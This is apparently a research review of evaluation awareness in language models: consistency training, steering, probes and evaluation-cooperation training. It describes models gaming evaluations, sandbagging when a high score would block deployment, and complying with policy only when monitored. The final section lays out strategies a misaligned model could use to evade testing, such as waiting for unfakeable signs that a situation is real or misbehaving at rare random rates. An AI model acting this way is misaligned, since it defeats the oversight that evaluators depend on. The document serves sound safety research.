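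The language test matters because a notice of testing can have a larger effect outside English. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, tested four open models in English and five Indian languages. They varied the framing within each language, whereas Ahmed and colleagues had compared an Urdu header with a casual English prompt. When a notice described the conversation as a scored safety evaluation, refusals of harmful requests rose by 10.6 points in English and by an average of 14.4 points in the Indian languages. A model trained only on English pairs could still show the full 14.4-point rise in those languages.

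Garg and colleagues also included a notice that responses were being logged to improve the service, which raised refusals by only 2.5 points on average. A notice that an AI safety team would review the logs raised them by another 4.6 points. An evaluator can compare the two notices to distinguish a reaction to safety review from a reaction to any mention of logging. On harmless requests, the evaluation notice increased refusals by 4.5 points in the Indian languages and 1.1 in English.

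When a header contains instructions, one prompt can test both whether the model follows them and whether it ignores the exam framing. If an exam header asks for JSON, the model should reply in JSON with the same answer it gives when a casual user asks for JSON. If it replies in ordinary prose, training has gone too far, and if it uses JSON but gives a different answer, training hasn't gone far enough.

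The test with a planted earlier answer gives some idea of how these methods might perform over several turns. Gemma repeated the planted wrong answer on 79% of questions before training, 77% after AttCT and 68% after ACT, but on only 39% after BCT and 37% after RMCT. AttCT and ACT therefore had little effect here, although both had worked well on suggestions in a single message.

A test with several turns should also include good reasons to change an answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes a two-turn test that separates giving in to unsupported pressure from revising an answer in response to evidence, and reports that reducing the first often reduces the second. In the multiplication example, a model that wrongly gives 99,142 for 347 × 286 might receive either pressure ("the examiner marked that wrong") or evidence ("347 × 200 is 69,400 and 347 × 86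 is 29,842, so add them again"). A model that keeps its answer in both cases has become resistant to evidence as well as pressure.

The control can account for much of the improvement. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned models on the BCT targets with the suggestions removed from the prompts. On Gemma, this produced two thirds of BCT's reduction on the trained cue, but on Llama it made the model follow suggestions slightly more.

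Two copies of the plain prompt make a poor control for ACT and AttCT. The model in training starts as an exact copy of the frozen one, so on identical prompts their activations and attention weights already match, the loss is zero, and training changes nothing. A better control would add an irrelevant line, such as "Welcome back!", to one of the prompts.

### First tokens and merged weights

Two shortcuts can distort any of these tests. The first is to read a model's answer from the probabilities it gives to the first token of its reply. This saves time because the model doesn't have to write anything, but Llama often begins its answer with a bracket, as in "(B)", and its vocabulary includes tokens that join the bracket to the letter. Gupta and colleagues' first scoring program did not count those tokens, and its results differed from the written answers on 6.9% of test prompts for the original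 Llama and on 19.7% after BCT. This error alone made BCT seem at first to make the model more susceptible to new cues.

Exam framing makes this mistake more likely, because a reply to an exam prompt may begin with "Method", while a reply to a casual prompt may begin with the answer. Gupta and colleagues used written answers for their main test results. Where they still used token probabilities, they required these to agree with the written answers on at least 97% of prompts, although they didn't run that check on every model.

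The other shortcut is merging LoRA's adapter, the small additions it makes to the weights, into the original weights. Developers often do this to make the model simpler to run. The original weights are usually in bf16, a 16-bit number format with low precision. For example, the next number bf16 can represent after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. Merging can therefore erase part of what the model learned.

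Before looking at the results, the researchers set a limit on how much merging could change the answers and the main rates, and 48 of 51 trained models exceeded it. Most of the changes in the rates were small. Merging weakened RMCT the most, probably because RMCT's changes to the weights were small and widely spread. On Gemma, the model followed wrong suggestions more often after merging, by 3.3 percentage points for the trained cue and 5.9 for new ones. Researchers who want to know what a method taught should test the unmerged model, and a developer who plans to release the merged version has to test that one too.

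### When both training prompts look like training

Even careful tests may find no improvement because the training pairs had nothing to teach. Elstner worried that a model might treat every prompt in such training as a test, which would leave no difference to correct. Suppose the earlier model, with misbehaviour in 2% of tests and 10% of real tasks, recognises nine in ten of the casual training prompts as artificial. Its rate on the casual prompts is then

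0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

The gap between the two training prompts is 0.8 points instead of 8, and the RMCT training signal shrinks in proportion. At 128 responses per prompt, the measured gap on a single task has a standard error of about 1.9 points, more than twice the gap itself. If the model recognises all the casual prompts as artificial, the training signal is only noise.

BCT's loss wouldn't vanish in this way, because the model still has to learn to write the reference reply under a different header. But if the model would give that reply in a test, copying it teaches the model nothing about real use.

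Training can also create the problem. If the developer uses test behaviour as the reference, the model can reduce its misbehaviour rate on the casual prompts to 2% by learning to recognise them as tests. The model then fully satisfies the objective but still misbehaves in 10% of real tasks.

A developer can check for this before training by comparing the gap within the invented pairs with the gap between tests and logged requests from real users. In the example, the gap would be close to zero within the invented pairs and about eight points between tests and real requests. The developer would need about 135 comparable tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 10%. During training, a warning sign would be a reward or loss that is tiny from the start while the gap on real requests stays the same.

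The developer can also check whether the model distinguishes the two prompts in a pair. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asks models directly whether a prompt comes from an evaluation or from deployment. Heidari and colleagues used probes, which reached an AUROC above 0.7 in all six of their models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A value of 0.7 is too low to judge a single pair reliably, but averages over many pairs could still be useful. If the casual training prompts score like tests while real requests score much lower, the pairs are unlikely to teach the model much about deployment. The test prompts, casual training prompts and real requests need similar formats, because otherwise a probe may measure only the difference in format.

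### Consistent only where consistency is tested

The model may learn to behave consistently only on prompts that resemble the training pairs, as Imran and colleagues warned. In use, it receives each prompt without the matching version, so it would have to detect the style of the training prompts. This is quite possible if another model wrote all the training prompts from the same instructions.

The two failures leave different results. The table continues the example, with test behaviour as the reference and all gaps in percentage points.

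| What happened | Gap within training pairs, before training | Gap within training pairs, after training | Gap between tests and real use, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training worked | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Both prompts already looked like tests | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| The model is consistent only on prompts like the pairs | 8 | 0 | 8 |

New pairs from the same generator would give the same misleading zero as the training pairs, so the last column needs real requests, or at least prompts that other people wrote by a different method.

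To test whether the style of the training pairs is responsible, a developer could take real requests on which the model still misbehaves and rewrite them in the style of the training prompts, keeping the task and stakes the same. A second set of rewrites, in an unrelated style, would serve as a control. If misbehaviour falls from 10% to 2% only in the first set, the model's good behaviour depends on the style of the training prompts.

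This still wouldn't show that the model has worked out that somebody is checking its consistency and adjusted its behaviour. The models in Gupta and colleagues' study ignored suggestions placed before the answer options and followed those placed after them, but nothing indicates that they had worked out anything about their training. Narrow learning is the simpler explanation, and training on more varied prompts may be enough to fix it.

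Deliberate gaming would be harder to fix, because the model might recognise the new prompts too. There is some reason to take it seriously, since OpenAI reports that towards the end of reinforcement learning for capabilities, some models reasoned at length about how they might be monitored or graded. The best evidence of gaming would be reasoning in which the model identifies a prompt as a consistency check and changes its plan as a result. The absence of such reasoning would be only weak evidence against gaming, especially after BCT, which can teach a model not to mention a cue that still affects it.

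A developer could also check these tests by training a model to behave differently in evaluations and in deployment, applying consistency training, and seeing whether the tests detect any remaining difference. Africa points out that rewarding a model for behaving differently in evaluations may produce that behaviour without the ability to infer that it is being evaluated. Such a model might react only to a particular phrase, and removing that reaction would provide little evidence about a model that notices an implausible salary or a user with suspiciously perfect grammar.

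## Whether evaluation awareness is removed at its source

Ahmed and colleagues suggested that rewarding consistency might reduce evaluation awareness "at the source", but they didn't say what the source is. There are at least four candidates:

- the cues in the prompt, such as a list of marks
- the model's internal representation of being tested
- the link from that representation to the model's behaviour
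- the training pressure that made the link pay, for example by giving more reward to models that worked out what a grader wanted.

The representation and the link are easy to confuse because either can close the gap between tests and deployment. Suppose a model's behaviour depends only on whether it takes a task for a test. The gap is then a product:

misbehaviour in deployment − misbehaviour in tests = (q_test − q_real) × (m_unaware − m_aware)

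Here q_test and q_real are the shares of tests and of real tasks that the model classifies as tests. m_aware and m_unaware are its misbehaviour rates on tasks it does and does not classify as tests. The earlier example of 2% misbehaviour in tests and 10% in deployment fits a model that classifies 90% of tests and 10% of real tasks as tests, and misbehaves on 1% of the tasks it classifies as tests and 11% of the others. The gap is (0.9 − 0.1) × (11 − 1) = 8 percentage points.

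If the tests become so realistic that the model recognises only 10% of them, its misbehaviour in tests rises to 10% and the gap closes, but the model still behaves better whenever it suspects a test. The gap also closes if training makes the model misbehave equally often whether or not it suspects a test, even if it still recognises 90% of tests. RMCT rewards outcomes, so it responds only to the product of how often the model recognises tests and how much that recognition changes its behaviour. Its success therefore wouldn't show which of the two had changed.

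| Possible source | Another remedy that acts on it | What consistency training does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Cues in the prompt | More realistic tests | Leaves them in place, since every training pair needs a prompt with cues |
| Representation of being tested | Activation steering | ACT and AttCT work against it at the tokens they match; the other methods may or may not change it |
| Link to behaviour | Evaluation-cooperation training | Weakens it, at least on prompts like the training pairs |
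| Training pressure | Different training data or rewards | Leaves it as it was |

The case for removing the representation is strongest for ACT. If its loss reached zero, the model's activations on the exam prompt would equal those on the casual prompt at every matched token, and no probe could tell the prompts apart at those tokens. But the tokens of the exam header would still differ, and after sycophancy training, the attention heads that carry a cue still did so whenever the cue misled the model. Nobody seems to have run a probe for evaluation awareness before and after consistency training on test framings, so the evidence about each possible source comes from other kinds of training.

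### What remains when a model stops mentioning tests

In two open models from the Olmo 3 family, the representation of tests appeared well before the end of training. Had it appeared only late, a little more fine-tuning might have removed it. Heidari and colleagues applied their probe to four saved stages of each model: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after training on pairs of better and worse responses, and the final reasoning model. The probe could already separate benchmark prompts from user messages in the base models. Its performance improved considerably after supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off.

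The direction that the probe reads also settled at that point. The directions from any two of the later stages had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means that they are the same. Between the later stages and the base model, the similarity was only 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

Remarks about tests also became more common. From the base model to the supervised fine-tuned one, the share of responses with any hint of awareness rose from 0.5% to 3.7% at the smaller size and from 0.9% to 3.4% at the larger size, where the final model reached 6.1%. The change in format may explain part of this rise, because the base models answered directly, while the final models wrote out their reasoning and had more room for such remarks.

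Distinguishing exam questions from conversation helps a model trained on a lot of text predict what comes next, because the two continue differently. Removing that distinction could therefore damage a useful ability. However, Devbunova's concern about format also applies here, so the finding is weaker evidence about awareness than it seems.

Heidari and colleagues also pushed the activations towards the evaluation side of the probe's direction. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score for mentioning a test rose by about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in the smaller Olmo model and 0.2 in the larger one. But in four of the six models they studied, the probe's reading predicted such remarks no better than a random direction did. So pushing activations along a direction can change how a model writes about tests even if readings along that direction don't predict when it will mention them.

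*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* examines more directly what remains when a model's remarks about being tested are removed. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a particular property so that they can study that property. Here it is the Qwen model that learned, from documents about a fictional company, to print a marker (§) whenever it believed it was being evaluated. To remove its reasoning about tests, the researchers had another model edit those passages out of sample responses, then trained the organism to prefer the edited versions.

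The table compares the original Qwen model with the organism. The figures are percentages, covering remarks that call the prompt a test question for the first three sets and remarks expressing suspicion that somebody is testing the model for the others. The organism's figures come from runs in which the system prompt named it as one of the fictional company's models.

| Prompts | Original model remarks on it | Organism remarks on it | Organism prints the marker |
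|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.5 | 17.0 | 99.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 43.0 | 20.0 | 99.9 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 44.5 | 11.0 | 63.2 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 14.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| SG-Bench (jailbreaks) | 29.5 | 0.5 | 19.8 |
| WildChat (real user messages) | 9.5 | 1.0 | 14.8 |

On prompts that look like exam questions, the organism's remarks about being tested fell by half or more, but it still printed the marker. On harmful requests, it mostly stopped remarking on tests and rarely printed the marker either. It may no longer have recognised those tests, or it may never have learned to connect the marker with suspicion about someone's motives. The second explanation is plausible because the marker correlated across prompts with the original model's remarks about test questions (rank correlation 0.42) but not with its remarks about intent (−0.09).

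However, the marker rate depends on more than the question format. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation, the rate on HarmBench rose from 5.0% to 94.3%. When it stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every prompt set for which the paper reports that condition, including MMLU.

BCT could have a similar effect on remarks about tests, because it also fine-tunes a model on reasoning that leaves them out. But the researchers rewarded the model organism for printing the marker, which gave it an incentive to keep recognising tests. Consistency training would not provide that incentive. The experiment shows that a model can stop making most of its remarks about tests and still react to tests, but not that this usually happens.

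Silent recognition is harder to find in an ordinary model, which has no marker. The researchers tried to predict the marker from the organism's activations using three kinds of tool, all built on the original model. When applied just before the reasoning began, the best version of each reached a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 over four sets of prompts. A probe built from the same 16 pairs of prompts that Heidari and colleagues used had a median of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. A drop in this probe's reading after consistency training would therefore be weak evidence that recognition had gone.

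Remarks alone can be misleading in released models too. The same paper cites tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet spontaneous mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two models, which on its own would have suggested that awareness was disappearing. The 45.5% may overstate what Opus 4.6 recognised during the task, because being asked afterwards can prompt a model to notice something it had missed.

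### Training that makes recognition pay

A model can come to reason more about being tested without any training on alignment evaluations, which test whether it acts as its developers intend. In September 2025, OpenAI first reported that this happened during part of the reinforcement learning of its o3 model, a stage that rewarded capability and came before any safety training. The share of responses on alignment evaluations that mentioned being in such an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability evaluations, that share stayed at zero.

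OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading or oversight that the scenario doesn't mention. Metagaming rose on both kinds of evaluation. In at least one scenario it rose while the reasoning stayed roughly the same length, so longer reasoning alone can't explain the increase.

One comparison suggests that incentives affect how much a model reasons about being evaluated. In a question-answering test, OpenAI told the model that it was in an evaluation and that scoring above some threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, scoring *below* the threshold would block it. Over the course of training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the first version, where the model could gain by doing badly on purpose. Both versions used the same cue to announce the evaluation, so exposure to cues can't explain the difference.

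Later alignment training had uneven effects. The table shows the percentage of o3's responses that contained metagaming at the end of the ability-focused stage and in the released model. It then shows the percentage that contained misaligned actions, where OpenAI reports it.

| Scenario | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| A coding task that can't be completed | 62.1 → 58.3 | not given |
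| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5 → 54.5 | 1.7 → 10.8 |
| Logs that the model is under pressure to falsify | 54.9 → 2.7 | 95.2 → 0.7 |

OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the apparent success in the last row means the model stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing that reasoning down. It warns that training against a model's written reasoning, or against probes, may teach the model to avoid detection. This warning is also relevant to ACT, because ACT changes the activations that a probe reads.

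Filtering the training data may not help much either. Hobbhahn describes a short training run by Apollo Research and OpenAI that excluded every transcript showing evaluation awareness. Awareness still increased during the run. He takes this as a sign that developers should expect evaluation awareness by default when they train models with reinforcement learning.

These findings concern reasoning more than behaviour. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary rewards can strengthen the link between reasoning and behaviour. The researchers first trained the open model Kimi K2.6 on documents and sample tasks that gave it four traits: a goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a habit of treating rules as means to an end, a willingness to act on probabilities, and knowledge of how oversight works. None of this material showed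 the model behaving differently when unobserved.

They then applied reinforcement learning in settings where a company policy conflicts with helping the user. In one, the model advises customers who need only a free plan, but a sales playbook says to recommend the paid one. A file in the model's working folder states whether anyone is monitoring the session, and the playbook warns that violating it could get the model taken out of service. Every training session was monitored, and the reward depended only on the quality of the work and compliance with the policy.

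Under these conditions, a policy that always complies earns the same reward as one that complies only when monitored. Across three settings, the gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance grew from 1–18 percentage points before reinforcement learning to 43–95 points afterwards. In monitored sessions, 92–100% of compliant responses after training came with reasoning about oversight as a means to an end, compared with 2–26% before.

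Reinforcement learning alone wasn't enough to produce this gap. A control model without the implanted traits developed no gap in two of the three settings. In the third, its behaviour depended less on monitoring, and that dependence came from following the policy rather than from reasoning about oversight. Among the other base models, the effect appeared fully in only one, partially in a second, and not at all in the Nemotron models. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues argue that frontier training could plausibly produce each trait. Their argument is reasonable, but it is unknown whether all four traits occur together in a released model.

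The trained model showed almost no sign of suspecting an evaluation. Its behaviour depended instead on whether it was being monitored, so training on pairs of exam and casual prompts wouldn't change this. A developer could pair monitored sessions with unmonitored ones and use RMCT to equalise how often the model recommends the paid plan. This would give the two policies different rewards for the first time. The choice of reference matters here too, because copying the monitored behaviour would give every customer worse advice.

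Elstner worries that a model may treat every training prompt as a test. A similar worry applies here, because somebody is observing any session that contributes to a reward, whatever the file says. Further reinforcement learning on monitored sessions could also restore the link afterwards. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility.

### What Anthropic changed, and what happened next

Anthropic tried to reduce the training pressure towards evaluation awareness by leaving honeypot-like prompts out of Claude Opus 4.5's training. According to the system card, the safety report published with the model, the company only removed data and environments and did not penalise the awareness itself. An early snapshot mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose again as training continued.

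Anthropic can't fully explain the rise. It hypothesizes that training Opus 4.5 to reason about the motives behind users' requests contributed, since testing is one possible motive. If so, the training pressure is partly a side effect of teaching a skill developers want, because a model that doesn't consider why someone wants a piece of information is easier to misuse.

Reports on later models give no sign of a lasting fix. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model's activations indicated that it privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural audit. Awareness showed in the activations alone in 6.5% of turns, and in the text in 1.1%. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* reports that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview did, although a public auditing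 tool suggested the opposite. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* argues that Anthropic's methods still underestimate the awareness, partly because reading a model's reasoning misses whatever it doesn't write down.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant evaluation awareness, which it did not always put into words. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use. Anthropic had so far found only modest effects on behaviour.

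The cards can't isolate the effect of removing the honeypot-like data, because each model also differs from the last in size, data and much else, and some of the tests changed too. They do suggest that awareness can rise without a matching rise in misbehaviour, as one would expect if the link between them were weak.

### Suppressing recognition during a test

Activation steering leaves the training alone and interferes with the representation while the model runs. In the Opus 4.5 experiments, Anthropic changed the residual stream at the model's middle layer:

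h′ = h − 0.25 × N × v

Here h is the original vector for a token, v is a unit vector pointing towards "this is an evaluation", and N is the average length of the vectors at that layer. Stronger steering began to produce strange output. Anthropic obtained some directions by subtracting activations on a prompt about a real user from those on a prompt about a test. It took others from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features people can inspect, and used directions for random features as a control.

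Similar steering had made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more, which suggests that its test scores were partly due to recognition. In Opus 4.5, the steering reduced mentions of tests, but its effects on behaviour were small:

- In automated audits, misaligned behaviour rose modestly. Random directions had a similar, weaker effect, so some of the rise came from disturbing the model at all.
- In two scenarios about sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime, nothing changed.
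- In a blackmail scenario, misaligned actions rose slightly under some of the directions and not under random ones.
- In a test of whether the model would help a developer mislead users, several directions made it do worse.

Anthropic infers that evaluation awareness affects Opus 4.5's behaviour less than Sonnet 4.5's, but notes that the steering directions and tests differed between the two. Steering may instead have failed to remove all of Opus 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. In *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, Hua notes that the model's mentions of tests never fell to zero, and recommends steering several layers at once until they do. A commenter objected that this might make the model less willing to mention tests without removing its recognition of them.

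Steering can fall well short of removing evaluation awareness. When researchers steered six layers of the § organism towards deployment, its marker rate on MMLU fell only from 99.7% to 90.6%, though on HarmBench it fell from 5.0% to 0.2%. A null result from steering is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator has some independent sign that the model no longer recognises the evaluation.

Steering can also remove too much evaluation awareness. In the example at the start of this section, the model would misbehave in 11% of tests if steering removed all recognition, but it misbehaves in only 10% of real tasks because it sometimes mistakes them for tests and behaves better. The error could be larger if the model also uses the representation for legitimate purposes. For Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse. Anthropic suggests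 in its system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse. If so, the model would also wonder about a test when faced with a real criminal, and the steered result would be too pessimistic.

The steering is applied only during the test, so it estimates what a model would do if it didn't recognise the evaluation, but doesn't change the deployed model. It could therefore serve as a check on consistency training, but not replace it. If steering along these directions changes the trained model's behaviour much more than steering along random ones, that behaviour still depends on recognising the evaluation.

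### Asking the model to cooperate with its evaluators

Evaluation-cooperation training aims to change how a model behaves when it recognises a test, rather than to prevent it from recognising tests. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs*, presented at ICML 2026, defines cooperation as helping evaluators form accurate beliefs about how the model behaves in deployment. In the experiments, a model cooperates by not changing its behaviour when it recognises an evaluation.

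The researchers fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents that present cooperation with evaluators as a fact about the world and, as a separate method, put an instruction to cooperate in the system prompt. Neither method needs matched framings or a reference response. As controls, they trained models on unrelated documents and on documents that encourage models to undermine evaluations.

The cooperation documents closed the gap between evaluation and deployment behaviour by 70–100% in five of seven model settings. In the other two, they did no better than the unrelated documents or the system prompt. With GPT-4.1-mini, the gap was initially 5 percentage points. It fell to zero after fine-tuning on the cooperation documents, stayed about the same after the unrelated documents, and grew to 20 points after the anti-cooperation documents. These differences are good evidence that the documents'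 content matters, since all three versions involved the same kind of fine-tuning.

In the project's preliminary results, the "gap" is the difference in misbehaviour between responses that mentioned an evaluation and responses that didn't. As the researchers acknowledged, this measure misses cases where the model recognises a test without saying so. The responses that mention a test may also come disproportionately from scenarios where the model would have behaved well anyway, and a model could reduce the gap by changing how selectively it mentions tests. Comparing behaviour under matched framings would avoid this, so the two approaches could usefully share their tests.

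Some early experiments used a model trained to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a function expects) to Python code only when it believed it was being evaluated. The gap in how often it added them was 51.5 points before any remedy, 40.2 after unrelated documents, 6.3 after the cooperation documents and 2.2 with steering. An artificial habit like this may be much easier to override than a behaviour that serves one of the model's own goals.

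When cooperation worked, it generally raised misbehaviour in responses that mentioned a test towards the level in responses that did not. Evaluators should want this, but it means a cooperative model can look worse than an uncooperative one. As with consistency training that copies deployment behaviour, the developer still has to fix whatever the tests reveal.

Critics doubt that the method will survive heavier training. Anthropic's written principles for Claude already ask for something similar, yet evaluation awareness remains a concern in its models. Developers also can't reward cooperation directly, because they would need to know how the model behaves when it is sure that nobody is checking. So reinforcement learning that rewards working out what the grader wants might overpower a disposition learned from documents. Supporters reply that the model needn't be trustworthy in general, only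 inclined to cooperate during evaluations. The experiments so far don't settle this, because they didn't train a cooperative model at length with reinforcement learning that rewarded the opposite.

### Invariance, unawareness and a model that waits

The case for invariance starts from the expectation that models will become more aware of being evaluated. *Eval-unawareness ≠ Eval-invariance* argues that realistic tests will become less effective over time, and that a model able to automate science would almost certainly notice when a task is part of an evaluation. It also treats invariance as the actual goal, because a model's awareness wouldn't matter if it followed the same policy everywhere.

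That last step assumes that evaluators can verify the invariance. But when a model keeps mentioning tests, its results are hard to trust, even if it would have acted the same anyway. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model talked so often about being evaluated.

A reply to the post objects that a model that could cause a catastrophe would probably have goals about how the world turns out. Such a model would have a reason to behave differently under evaluation, because bad behaviour there could lead to retraining that changes its goals. Making it behave the same whether or not it is being evaluated would then require solving most of what makes alignment difficult. On this view, consistency training could work well on habits, such as showing working when a prompt lists marks, but fail on models that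 could cause a catastrophe.

The same commenter sees more room to make evaluations realistic. Developers could collect deployment prompts that led earlier models to behave badly, give new models prompts from the same distribution, and inspect the responses by hand. The commenter concedes that neither this nor invariance would work on a sufficiently capable model, so the choice depends on which remains useful for longer. The two approaches can be combined, since consistency training also needs realistic prompts.

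*Deployment Awareness* describes a strategy that could get past both. A misaligned model behaves as intended by default and deviates only when it is confident that a situation is real. The model can do this without recognising any tests, as long as it understands that it will be tested before it is deployed and occasionally meets a real situation with details that nobody could easily fake.

By comparison, a model that sometimes misbehaves when it fails to notice a test is fairly easy to catch. If it recognises 99% of 1,000 tests, it misses about ten. If it has an 11% chance of misbehaving in each of those ten, the evaluator has a 69% chance of seeing at least one bad response. The cautious model produces no bad responses, however realistic the tests are.

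Consistency training won't change the cautious model unless the training pairs include a situation that the model treats as certainly real. Invented prompts are unlikely to qualify. Logged requests are better, because a model can't distinguish an exact replay from the original. But a model could stay cautious until it saw evidence that no test written today can contain. A commenter on the invariance post gives the example of the factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has yet factored.

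*Deployment Awareness* adds a strategy that doesn't require the model to recognise evaluations. A model that misbehaves at random in one of every 10,000 interactions has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a bad response. At a million interactions a day, it would misbehave about 100 times daily. Its framing gap is zero because it misbehaves at the same rate in tests and in deployment. An evaluator would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad response.

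These arguments concern what a strategic model could do, and there is little sign that current models do it. When OpenAI searched samples of real traffic, it confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT turns, and none of those cases showed awareness of being in deployment. However, a model that had adopted the cautious strategy might not write it down. The closest experimental parallel is the sales model that recommended the paid plan when, according to a file in its working folder, somebody was watching, and the free plan when nobody was. A model in ordinary use would have to infer whether it was being watched.
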